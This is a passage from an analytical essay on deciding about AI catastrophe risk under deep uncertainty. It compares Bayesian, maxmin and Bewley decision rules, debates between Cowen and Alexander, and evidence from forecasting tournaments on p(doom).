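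Gilboa and Marinacci accept that the urn is symmetrical but point out that most important questions are not. If you flip a coin to decide whether to bet for or against a 4-degree rise in global temperature, you have an even chance of winning. You can't infer the probability of the rise from this, because you have no reason to value the two bets equally. They argue that we usually know too much to assume symmetry and too little to single out one probability.

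Ambiguity aversion can also cost people money. Suppose you hold two tickets on Ellsberg's urn, one paying £1 on black and the other paying £1 on red or yellow. Together they pay £1 whatever happens. You prefer red to black, so you pay 5p to exchange the first ticket for one on red. You also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so you pay 5p to exchange the second. Together, the new tickets still pay £1 whatever happens, but you are 10p poorer. This argument works only against people who judge each bet in isolation. If you consider the tickets together, you can refuse the first exchange because it would turn a certain £1 into a gamble that pays nothing if the ball is black.

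John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, brought the case against assigning probabilities to every uncertain event to a wider public in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They accept probabilities for stable processes that people understand, such as games and mortality. For most large decisions, they advise people to first ask "What is going on here?" and then look for a plan that will still work if their expectations are wrong. In one of their examples, the raid on Osama bin Laden, advisers gave President Obama widely differing probabilities that bin Laden was in the house. Obama later complained that the figures disguised uncertainty. A Bayesian can answer that he still had to decide, and that an estimate of 50 per cent gave him a much better reason to send soldiers than an estimate of 5 per cent would have.

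Kay and King also cite the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, who said in August 2007, during the financial crisis, that markets had moved by 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If price changes followed a normal distribution, the chance of such a move on any one day would be about 1 in 10¹³⁷. Kay and King conclude that the probabilities described the bank's models rather than the world.

A Bayesian can agree and say that the bank forgot to allow for a mistake in its models. If it had given a 1 per cent chance to the models being wrong, and a 1 per cent chance to so large a movement on a given day if they were, it would have put the probability of the movement at about 1 in 10,000. After the first such day, it could have used Bayes' theorem to conclude that the models were almost certainly wrong. Kay and King can fairly object that both 1 per cent figures are invented, but those figures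 would have served the bank far better than the ones it calculated. There is no accepted model of AI catastrophe, so a person's probability for it has to come entirely from judgements of this kind.

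## How can one decide when no single probability is warranted?

Someone who thinks the evidence about AI catastrophe fits any probability from 0.1 to 10 per cent can use the whole range to make decisions. Economists call this state of belief a set of priors, meaning a set of probability distributions kept because the evidence does not single one out. Philosophers call it imprecise credence. For a Bayesian who follows Savage, the set contains only one distribution.

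A set can be defined by a comparison between events as well as by a range for one event. If a person believes only that AI is at least twice as likely to kill everyone by accident as through a deliberate attack, their set contains every distribution with P(accident) ≥ 2 × P(attack). Gilboa and Marinacci also use this kind of constraint as an example. The economist Truman Bewley argues in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* that some standard uses of classical statistics are "Knightian in spirit", and he treats confidence regions as another way to define sets. Someone who accepted the comparison of AI with past inventions could use the confidence bound from that series and keep every probability from 0 to 3 per cent.

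### The maxmin rule and Bewley's rule

A person with a set of priors gets many expected utilities for each act, one for each prior, and needs a rule for choosing between acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed one in 1989. Let C be the set, and let E_P[u(f)] be the expected utility of act f under the prior P. The value of f is its lowest expected utility over the set,

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], with P ranging over C,

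and one chooses the act with the highest value. This is the maxmin rule. Someone who uses it on Ellsberg's urn will bet on red, because the chance of black could be as low as zero.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for expected utility. They kept his requirement that a person can rank any two acts, but weakened the condition that leads to a single prior. They also assumed, among other things, that a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if they had a set of priors and used the maxmin rule, and the preferences determine the set uniquely.

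Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, first circulated in 1986, gave up the ranking instead. Under his rule a person prefers f to g only if

E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every P in C.

If the priors rank the acts differently, the person has no preference between them. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer. He offered the theory as a rigorous version of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

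Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, points out that the rules give up different parts of Savage's theory. Maxmin ranks all acts but violates the sure-thing principle, while Bewley's rule satisfies that principle but leaves some acts unranked. Hill notes that few people dispute Bewley's rule when it gives an answer, since choosing an act that is worse under every prior seems a bad idea. They disagree about what to do when it gives none. Some would keep the status quo, put off the decision or choose at random. Others would pick one prior from the set and use it consistently. Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues proposed in 2010 to use both rules, with maxmin completing the ranking where the priors disagree. Gilboa and Marinacci find keeping the status quo plausible as a description of organisations but report that many consider it less than rational.

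### Going ahead or holding back

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new kind of AI. In invented units of value, going ahead yields +10 if all goes well and −1,000 if a catastrophe follows. Holding back yields 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is

10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p,

which is zero when p is about 0.99 per cent.

| Probability of catastrophe | Rule | Expected value of going ahead | Decision |
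|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Expected value | 4.95 | Go ahead |
| 3% | Expected value | −20.3 | Hold back |
| 0.1% to 10% | Maxmin | −91 at worst | Hold back |
| 0.1% to 10% | Bewley | Between −91 and 8.99 | Keep the status quo |

In this example, a government that uses maxmin acts like a Bayesian government that puts the probability at 10 per cent, so the dispute about p(doom) becomes one about the top of the range. If the range ended at 0.9 per cent, the government would go ahead. If it ended at 100 per cent, because nobody could justify a lower maximum, the government would hold back however large the benefits were, as long as holding back was safe.

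Defenders of maxmin can reply that the set of priors should reflect a person's judgement, not include everything the evidence leaves open. But Hill explains that such a set also reflects the person's attitude to uncertainty. If two people have the same utilities and both use maxmin, the first is more averse to uncertainty than the second exactly when the first person's set contains the second's. A range of 0.1 to 10 per cent may therefore express weak evidence, a strong dislike of uncertainty, or both, and we cannot tell which from the person's choices. In climate policy, experts are supposed to supply the facts while society decides how cautious to be. If AI researchers gave a government a set of priors derived from their own choices, the set would include their own level of caution.

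A government could be less pessimistic and use a weighted average of the worst and best expected values, a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951. Here it would still hold back unless it gave the worst value less than about 9 per cent of the weight, because the worst value, −91, is about ten times as far from zero as the best, 8.99.

Under Bewley's rule, the decision can depend on which option counts as the status quo. The status quo is to hold back if nobody may build the AI without permission, but to continue if companies are already building it. In the second case, the government needs a reason to stop them that holds under every prior. Neither description of the status quo is obviously wrong, so people who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions.

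Bewley's rule does better with a third option. Suppose a safety measure costs 0.4 and halves the probability of catastrophe. Going ahead with the measure is worth

9.6(1 − p/2) − 1,000(p/2) = 9.6 − 504.8p.

Going ahead with the measure beats going ahead without it by about 0.1 when p is 0.1 per cent, and by about 50 when p is 10 per cent. Since the measure is better at every probability in the range, the government should not go ahead without it, even if that is the status quo. People who put the risk at 0.1 per cent and people who put it at 10 per cent can agree on this without settling on a number.

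Hill favours a rule that also considers the stakes. A person has several nested sets of priors. The narrow sets express judgements held with little confidence, and the wide ones express only those the person is very sure of. The more there is to lose, the wider the set they should use. Suppose a government tentatively puts the probability of a loss at 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, but is very sure only that it lies between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Using maxmin, it could accept a pilot project that would gain £10 or lose £1,000, because even at 0.8 per cent the expected gain is £1.92. It could use the wider range and refuse the same odds when the loss is everybody's life. This seems to match how many people think about extinction. On Hill's account, it also separates beliefs, which the sets express, from caution, which the choice of set expresses. But someone still has to decide how much confidence a given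 stake requires.

### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's reply

Tyler Cowen also thinks that the effects of AI are too uncertain for anyone's forecast to be worth much, but he concludes that "we should take the plunge", which neither maxmin nor Bewley's rule supports on its own. In a blog essay, Cowen (2023) compares AI with the printing press and fossil fuels, whose effects nobody foresaw. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also warns that people who discuss the future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism, because destroying is easier than creating and stories of destruction are therefore easier to tell.

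Alexander calls it the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he says he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case and criticizes three possible versions. One relies on the low base rate of things that kill humanity, and he answers it with the rival series of inventions and species.

Another version counts the possible outcomes and gives each an equal chance, so if extinction is one of 100, its chance is 1 per cent. Alexander applies this to his imaginary alien starship. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or customers for our uranium, or they might have died long ago, and each harmless possibility added to the list lowers the calculated chance of extinction. The last version gives any unproven claim no chance of being true. Alexander compares it to doctors who said there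 was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

He is right about all three. The scenario-counting version also fails because "catastrophe" covers many specific scenarios. Suppose there are 1,000 specific futures, each with a chance of 0.1 per cent, and everyone dies in 100 of them. Each future is very unlikely, but the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. Cowen's warning about pessimism is better, because it gives us a reason not to be impressed by the number and detail of stories about doom, and so to trust a high probability less. But going ahead in the earlier example requires a probability below 1 per cent, and the warning is no evidence that the probability is that low.

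Alexander does not answer Cowen's best argument. Cowen says Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety, American dominance and no truly radical change in technology, and that this period is ending whatever they do about AI. He concludes that "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table." He thinks a country that rejected AI would still face an uncertain future and might gain nothing. It would lose the benefits, including help against other threats to humanity's existence, and China might develop the technology instead.

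In terms of the example, Cowen denies that holding back is certain to yield 0. The table shows how the decision changes under three assumptions about the result of holding back. Going ahead has the same payoffs as before, and p again lies between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

| If the government holds back | Value of holding back | Maxmin | Bewley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad happens | 0 | Hold back | Keep the status quo |
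| Another disaster, which AI would have prevented, has a chance of 0.1% to 10% | −100 to −1 | Go ahead | Keep the status quo |
| Others build the same AI, with the same risk | −1,000p | Go ahead | Go ahead |

In the middle row, maxmin favours going ahead because the worst case is −91, compared with −100 for holding back. But if the chance of the other disaster were at most 9 per cent, the worst case for holding back would be −90, and the government should hold back. Cowen would have to claim that the world without AI is about as dangerous as the world with it, but someone who is radically agnostic has no way to compare two uncertain futures.

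His case is much stronger in the bottom row. If others will build the AI anyway and the risk is the same whoever builds it, going ahead is better by 10(1 − p). This is positive for every p below 1, so the conclusion doesn't require an estimate of p(doom). It does require the extra premise that one country's restraint would hardly change the risk. If restraint would reduce the probability of catastrophe by a fifth, going ahead is better only when p is below 4.8 per cent. Going ahead is then better under some priors and worse under others, and a government using maxmin should hold back. Going ahead is better throughout the range only if restraint would reduce the probability by less than 9 per cent.

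Cowen supports this premise by saying that no international cooperation is available, pointing to the weakness of the World Trade Organization and the United Nations. That is a political forecast, which people can check against treaties and negotiations. He also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. Both forecasts may be right, but Cowen is no longer a radical agnostic once he makes them, and his conclusion depends more on them than on the uncertainty.

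To conclude that anyone should hold back, Alexander too must add the premise that restraint is possible and would reduce the risk. His figure at the time, 33 per cent, makes going ahead worth −323 if holding back is safe, but if others would build the same AI with the same risk, going ahead is still better. With his figure, holding back is better if it produces a relative reduction in the probability of more than about 2 per cent, for example from 33 per cent to 32. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent needs a relative reduction of 9 per cent. So p(doom) does matter to the decision, mainly because it determines how effective restraint has to be.

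They disagree less about safety research. Cowen wants people to work on making AI safe and has funded some of that work. His support is consistent with his agnosticism if the work resembles the measure that costs 0.4, which is worth taking at any probability in the range.

Cowen's later statements are mostly about who bears the burden of proof. According to the summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state power over a risk that is "far from certain". In the same year he complained that twenty years of serious discussion had not produced a single model of how AI would destroy us. In an interview quoted in the blog post *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has never been convinced that AI will destroy the world. He still expects great upheaval, and *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*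 (Cowen and Balwit, 2025) predicts both an age of flourishing and a crisis about what it is to be a person.

These remarks make sense if the freedom to develop AI is the status quo and those who want to restrict it must show that restriction is better on every reasonable view. A Bayesian would answer that a 3 per cent risk is also far from certain, but that in the example it is more than enough to justify holding back.

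Other economists have analysed the choice with ordinary probabilities. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones of Stanford weighs faster growth against a given yearly chance of extinction. He finds that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, even very fast growth doesn't justify much risk. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a technology whose dangers society can learn about over time and found that the best policy is to adopt it gradually. Their result supports putting off part of the decision until more is known, an option missing from the tables.

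### Two bets that guarantee a profit

The main objection to sets of priors is that people who use them will sometimes turn down a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga made this argument in his 2010 paper *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. In his example, someone offers you two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other, and you know in advance that you will be offered both.

- Bet A: you lose 10 if H is true and win 15 if it is false.
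- Bet B: you win 15 if H is true and lose 10 if it is false.

If you take both bets, you gain 5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both. If you have a single credence p in H, the expected value of bet A is 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6. The expected value of bet B is 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every p meets at least one of these conditions, so a Bayesian who values each unit of money equally will always take at least one bet.

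Suppose your set of probabilities runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The lowest expected value is −5 for bet A and −7.5 for bet B. If you apply maxmin to each bet separately, you will refuse both.

You can avoid this by considering the bets together. The worst expected values are 5 for taking both, −5 for A alone, −7.5 for B alone and 0 for neither, so maxmin favours taking both. You will also follow through, because once you hold A, adding B raises your worst expected value from −5 to 5. So Elga's bets don't hurt someone who uses maxmin and looks ahead.

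They cause more trouble for Bewley's rule. Taking both bets is better than taking neither under every prior, so someone choosing a plan would prefer both. But suppose you have already taken A when B is offered. Adding B is better only if p is above 0.4, and some of your priors are below that. If holding A is now your status quo, you will refuse B. If you foresee this, you will refuse A as well, because accepting it means ending up with A alone, which is no better than nothing under some of your priors. To get the 5, you have to make the whole plan your status quo and stick to it.

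Elga considered replies of this sort and objected to them. Suppose one person has turned down A and another was never offered it. Both now have the same money and beliefs, and someone offers each of them B. If the second person may refuse, it seems odd to say that the first must accept because of an earlier offer that is gone. A defender can answer that the first person's whole course of action was unreasonable, but that refusing B is no worse for them than for the second person. This answer is consistent, but it means one can no longer judge each choice only by its consequences.

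### Soares's case against maxmin

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, criticized the maxmin rule in a series of LessWrong posts in 2014. He argued that it does not even make people cautious. In one of his examples, with the figures changed here, you face one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open its left or right drawer. The left drawer holds £2 in one box and £10 in the other. The right drawer, in either box, gives you a 1 per cent chance of winning £99,400 and a 99 per cent chance of losing £1,000, which is worth £4 on average. Maxmin guards against unknown probabilities but not against gambles with known ones, so someone who applies it to money will open the right drawer, because £4 is more than £2, and will nearly always lose £1,000.

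Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. Someone who would be ruined by losing £1,000 should assign that loss a very low utility, and they will then avoid the gamble if they maximise expected utility. The example undermines the claim that we need maxmin to avoid ruin. It doesn't refute maxmin itself, because people who use that rule also work with utilities and can treat the loss the same way.

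He also argues that the rule is arbitrary because it assumes the worst about how a coin is weighted but not about which side it lands on. A government that assumed the worst about everything would value both going ahead and holding back at −1,000, since an asteroid might strike even if it held back. Defenders answer that we have good evidence for some probabilities and should assume the worst only about the others. That is sensible, but Knight himself thought the difference was one of degree, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

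Soares shows that a Bayesian would choose as the maxmin rule recommends if he believed that a hostile nature set the unknown probabilities after seeing his decision. Soares rightly finds this belief absurd, but people can guard against the worst case without holding it. Engineers, for example, design bridges for extreme winds without believing that anything hostile controls the wind. Soares also allows that the rule may be a useful habit for people, who are often overconfident.

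In another of his examples, one tennis player would beat the other 99 times out of 100, but you don't know which is better. A bookmaker lets you bet on either player. You will win £2 if she wins and lose £1 if she loses. Whichever player you choose, the worst expected value is 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −£0.97, so maxmin leads you to refuse a bet that seems very generous.

You can avoid this by tossing a fair coin to choose the player. Your chance of picking the winner is then one half, whoever is better, and the bet is worth 50p. But once the coin has landed and you know you are about to back, say, the taller player, your worst expected value is −£0.97 again and you will want to withdraw. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay almost 50p to have someone place the bet for you without telling you how the coin landed. A Bayesian facing this bet would never pay to avoid free information.

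This inconsistency over time could affect policy. A government might make a sensible plan for how to respond to each possible result of a safety test, then no longer want to follow it once the result arrives. It could bind itself to the plan in advance by law.

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed instead using only sets of priors that cannot produce such conflicts. In the tennis example, the set would have to include priors on which the coin tends to pick the weaker player. The worst case is then −£0.97 both before and after the toss. You would be consistent, but you would refuse the bet, and tossing the coin would no longer help you.

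Hill calls choice over time the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics. He adds that even if the objections to sets of priors are sound, they have to be weighed against the advantage of letting the quality of the evidence influence decisions. That seems fair for someone deciding about AI. A person who follows Savage's theory won't refuse a free 5, but following it requires a single probability, which someone deciding about AI lacks.

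### Knightian ideas among rationalists and effective altruists

Some rationalists use sets of priors themselves. Since 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, at first with Alexander Appel, has developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism. An AI system has to act in a world that contains things more complicated than itself, including other AI systems, so no hypothesis it can compute will describe that world completely. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Kosoy therefore allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An example is the hypothesis that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no claim about the rest. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions under which every second digit is 0. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case, as in the example of the two slot machines.

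Infra-Bayesianism also deals with the problem of the tennis bet. After the coin lands, an infra-Bayesian bettor still takes into account what her plan would have earned if the coin had landed the other way. Averaged over both results, the plan is worth 50p whichever player is better, so she keeps the bet. Unlike Bayesian updating, this method requires her to consider an outcome she knows did not happen, and to update in a way that depends on her values as well as on what she has learned. Kosoy developed the theory to prove things about artificial agents, and it does not specify which probabilities of catastrophe people should include in their sets.

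Anthony DiGiovanni, who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that aims to prevent future suffering, applies imprecise credences to people's own decisions. In a series of posts for the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, he discusses altruists who want to do the most good overall, counting everyone equally wherever and whenever they live. He argues that they are unaware of most of the ways their actions could matter. Work on AI safety might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also speed up AI development, or change who controls the technology and what they do with it for thousands of years. DiGiovanni rejects the assumption that effects nobody has thought of will cancel out, because he thinks we have no evidence for that either. He concludes that such altruists should have wide sets of priors, and that for most choices, which action is better will depend on which prior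 in the set one uses.

The safety measure that costs 0.4 shows how easily this can happen. At the bottom of the range, the measure was only 0.1 better than going ahead without it. If it might also have unforeseen effects worth anything between −1 and +1, it is no longer better under every prior, so Bewley's rule no longer supports adopting it.

Many effective altruists find this hard to accept because it threatens their reasons for working on AI safety and on nearly every other project they choose for its effects on the distant future. They can reply that they know at least the direction of some effects. For example, people can correct later mistakes only if humanity survives. DiGiovanni would ask how they know that the survivors will do more good than harm. If he is right, altruists who still have to choose will need other grounds, such as the effects they can foresee or their duties to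 people alive now.

Like Cowen, DiGiovanni thinks that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of such large changes. But in DiGiovanni's view, this ignorance is no better a reason for going ahead than for holding back.

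## Can a probability of AI catastrophe be checked or justified?

A person whose probabilities for AI catastrophe range from 0.1 to 10 per cent could narrow that range by finding out whose judgement to trust. The people who forecast AI catastrophe also forecast particular elections, wars and coups. These are one-off events too, but we can score the forecasts within months instead of waiting for a catastrophe.

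### Scoring forecasts of one-off events

A forecaster can be calibrated on events that have little in common. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to each of 200 events as different as an election result, a ceasefire and a rise in interest rates, about 140 of them should happen. A frequentist who can't place any of these events in a series of similar events can still treat the forecaster's judgements as a series, much as Knight grouped a manager's decisions.

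Dawid proved in a 1982 paper that a coherent forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast, as weather forecasters do, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any part of the record selected by a rule that uses only earlier results, such as the days after rain. This kind of selection rule also appears in von Mises's condition of randomness. So a person who states credences is also committed to a claim about frequencies, which may turn out to be false. If a coherent forecaster's record never becomes calibrated, something has happened to which they gave a probability of zero.

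Calibration alone is a weak test. If 500 out of 1,000 events happen, someone who says 50 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing about which events to expect. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which give each forecast a penalty. The most common is the Brier score, the squared distance from the truth also used in the accuracy argument for coherence. Always saying 50 per cent gives an average score of 0.25. Someone who says 90 per cent for half of the events and 10 per cent for the rest, and is calibrated at both levels, averages 0.09.

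The Brier score also rewards honesty. If your credence is q and you report p, your expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The logarithmic score, the −ln penalty common in machine learning, is proper too. The two rules differ most at the extremes. Someone who gives an event no chance and then sees it happen gets a Brier penalty of 1 but an infinite logarithmic one.

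### What rounding costs forecasters

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this story and then tests whether forecasters' numbers contain information that vaguer language would lose.

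Friedman and colleagues used data from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. They tried two bins, to match reports that say only "we judge that" something is so; three, to match low, moderate and high confidence; and seven, to match a list of phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely". If the finer distinctions had been noise, rounding would not have made the forecasts less accurate, and it might have improved them by restraining overconfident people.

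| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Increase with seven equal bins | Increase with three bins | Increase with two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' figures are so large partly because their penalties were often already close to zero. Someone who says 98 per cent and is right gets a penalty of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 75 per cent multiplies the penalty by 156, to 0.0625. The superforecasters' median loss with two bins was smaller, at 142 per cent. Every group still lost accuracy, and the best forecasters lost the most.

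The study supports numbers over vague words, but it gives less support to very fine distinctions. Most people's forecasts lost little accuracy when Friedman and colleagues rounded them to seven levels. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels, well short of the hundred that Alexander praises, though that count is conservative because it includes only statistically detectable differences. An hour of randomly assigned training in probability improved people's ability to make such distinctions. Education and skill with numbers predicted almost none of the variation in this ability once Friedman and colleagues allowed for forecasting skill.

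These were one-off events by ordinary standards. In a later chapter, the same five researchers (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) acknowledge that many people doubt whether unique events can have probabilities, and mention the reply that all events are unique in some way. The tournament gives that reply some practical content, because the judgements varied measurably in quality.

But it covered only short periods. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot describe forecasts several years ahead. The results for small probabilities are also mixed. When they rounded forecasts between 0 and 14 per cent to the midpoint of that range, the superforecasters' scores became much worse. Across all forecasters, the average score became worse but the median improved slightly. At best this shows that some people can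 tell a 1 per cent event from a 7 per cent one, but it cannot show that anyone can tell 1 per cent from one in a million. For the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues changed every forecast of 0 to 1 per cent to avoid infinite penalties.

### Induction, deduction and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters' track records are valuable in geopolitics. In their 2024 essay for Normal Tech, they identify only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a particular probability of human extinction by AI: generalising from past cases, deducing the number from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

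Narayanan and Kapoor treat generalising from past cases as a matter of degree. It is easiest for coin tosses. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by a fifth depending on which drivers it counts, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. Greece's possible departure from the euro was harder to compare with past cases, though Tetlock suggested treating it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI harder still, arguing that the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

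Deduction can produce a probability for an event with no past cases if the theory is good enough. The risk from asteroids is an example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests and some physics show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Together these give a probability for a catastrophe that nobody has recorded. For AI, people have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates are less reliable than the asteroid calculation and don't address loss of control.

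Even plentiful data may not be enough to justify a probability of catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. When the chance that an attack kills more than a given number of people is plotted against that number on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. If the line continued to the whole human population, the chance that terrorists would kill everyone in the next 50 years would be about 3 in a billion. But the data cover only about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. Over that distance, changing the slope by 0.1 changes the answer by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, and the measured slope had varied between 1.5 and 3. The asteroid calculation works because astronomers have a physical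 reason to expect their line to continue.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the remaining method, judgement, still needs one of the other two and only excuses the forecaster from explaining which was used. This is a little unfair, since a sceptic can examine the reasons behind a judgement such as Carlsmith's even if those reasons do not determine the figures. Weak analogies and incomplete theories can also move a reasonable person's credence a little, but they rarely move everyone's by the same amount. This is a serious problem if a government has to defend the resulting probability to people who disagree.

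Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for unique events in principle, so they allow that better evidence could justify a probability of AI extinction, though they do not expect to see such evidence.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Their main example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which they call the best exercise of its kind. From June to October, superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, and tried to persuade one another. Since nobody could yet score forecasts for 2100, the institute also paid bonuses to people who gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

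The AI experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent. A quarter of them gave 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of them gave 1 per cent or more. Their lower quartile was too close to zero to read from the institute's graph. So after months of discussion, the experts' upper quartile was still at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

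Few participants in the tournament changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues call this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. Failure to agree does not alone prove that they were looking for confirmation, since two coherent people who interpret the evidence differently need not converge. But Karger and colleagues also report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates and not for near ones, where the results would soon have shown who was right. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the distant future.

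Both groups may have been unusual. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted its report as saying that about 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had been to an effective altruism meetup. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The medians therefore reflect only the people who took part and stayed, whose views may differ from those of AI experts in general.

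The wording of the question had a much larger effect, at least on the public. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by AI as a percentage, and the median answer was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". As titotal recounts, the median answer was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. People seem to answer 1 per cent or more because they are asked for a percentage, and seem to give very long odds because of the lightning example. An institute employee guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but added that there is very little research on forecasting low probabilities.

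The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million.

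On the olympiad result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI should now favour the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. The other three measures also favour the experts, but all four reflect the same rapid progress, so one shouldn't multiply their ratios as if they were independent. Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses these numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. They based that advice on earlier research in which specialists forecast less well than trained generalists.

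Someone who forecasts AI progress well might still be wrong about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, though many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events, which suit such a rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. That is a good reason to use medians for short-term questions, but a median improves extinction forecasts only if people's errors are not all in the same direction.

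After the tournament, Hadshar and other researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the best questions they found would, on average, be expected to close the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about 1 point. The groups were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, including through extinction, population collapse or lasting misery. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement may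 therefore be about how soon and how badly things could go wrong.

### Can anyone detect an exaggerated small risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all such track records are useless for judging forecasts of extinction. If one forecaster puts the chance at 1 per cent and another at one in a million, the first may have the better record on ordinary questions and still overestimate the chance of rare events by a factor of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no scoring rule penalises this enough for anyone to notice, and call the error "simply empirically undetectable".

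They support the claim with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who judge different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F reports the true probabilities. G does too, except that G reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. If constant factors are left out, each must forecast about a hundred million events under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, before F has a 95 per cent chance of the better average score.

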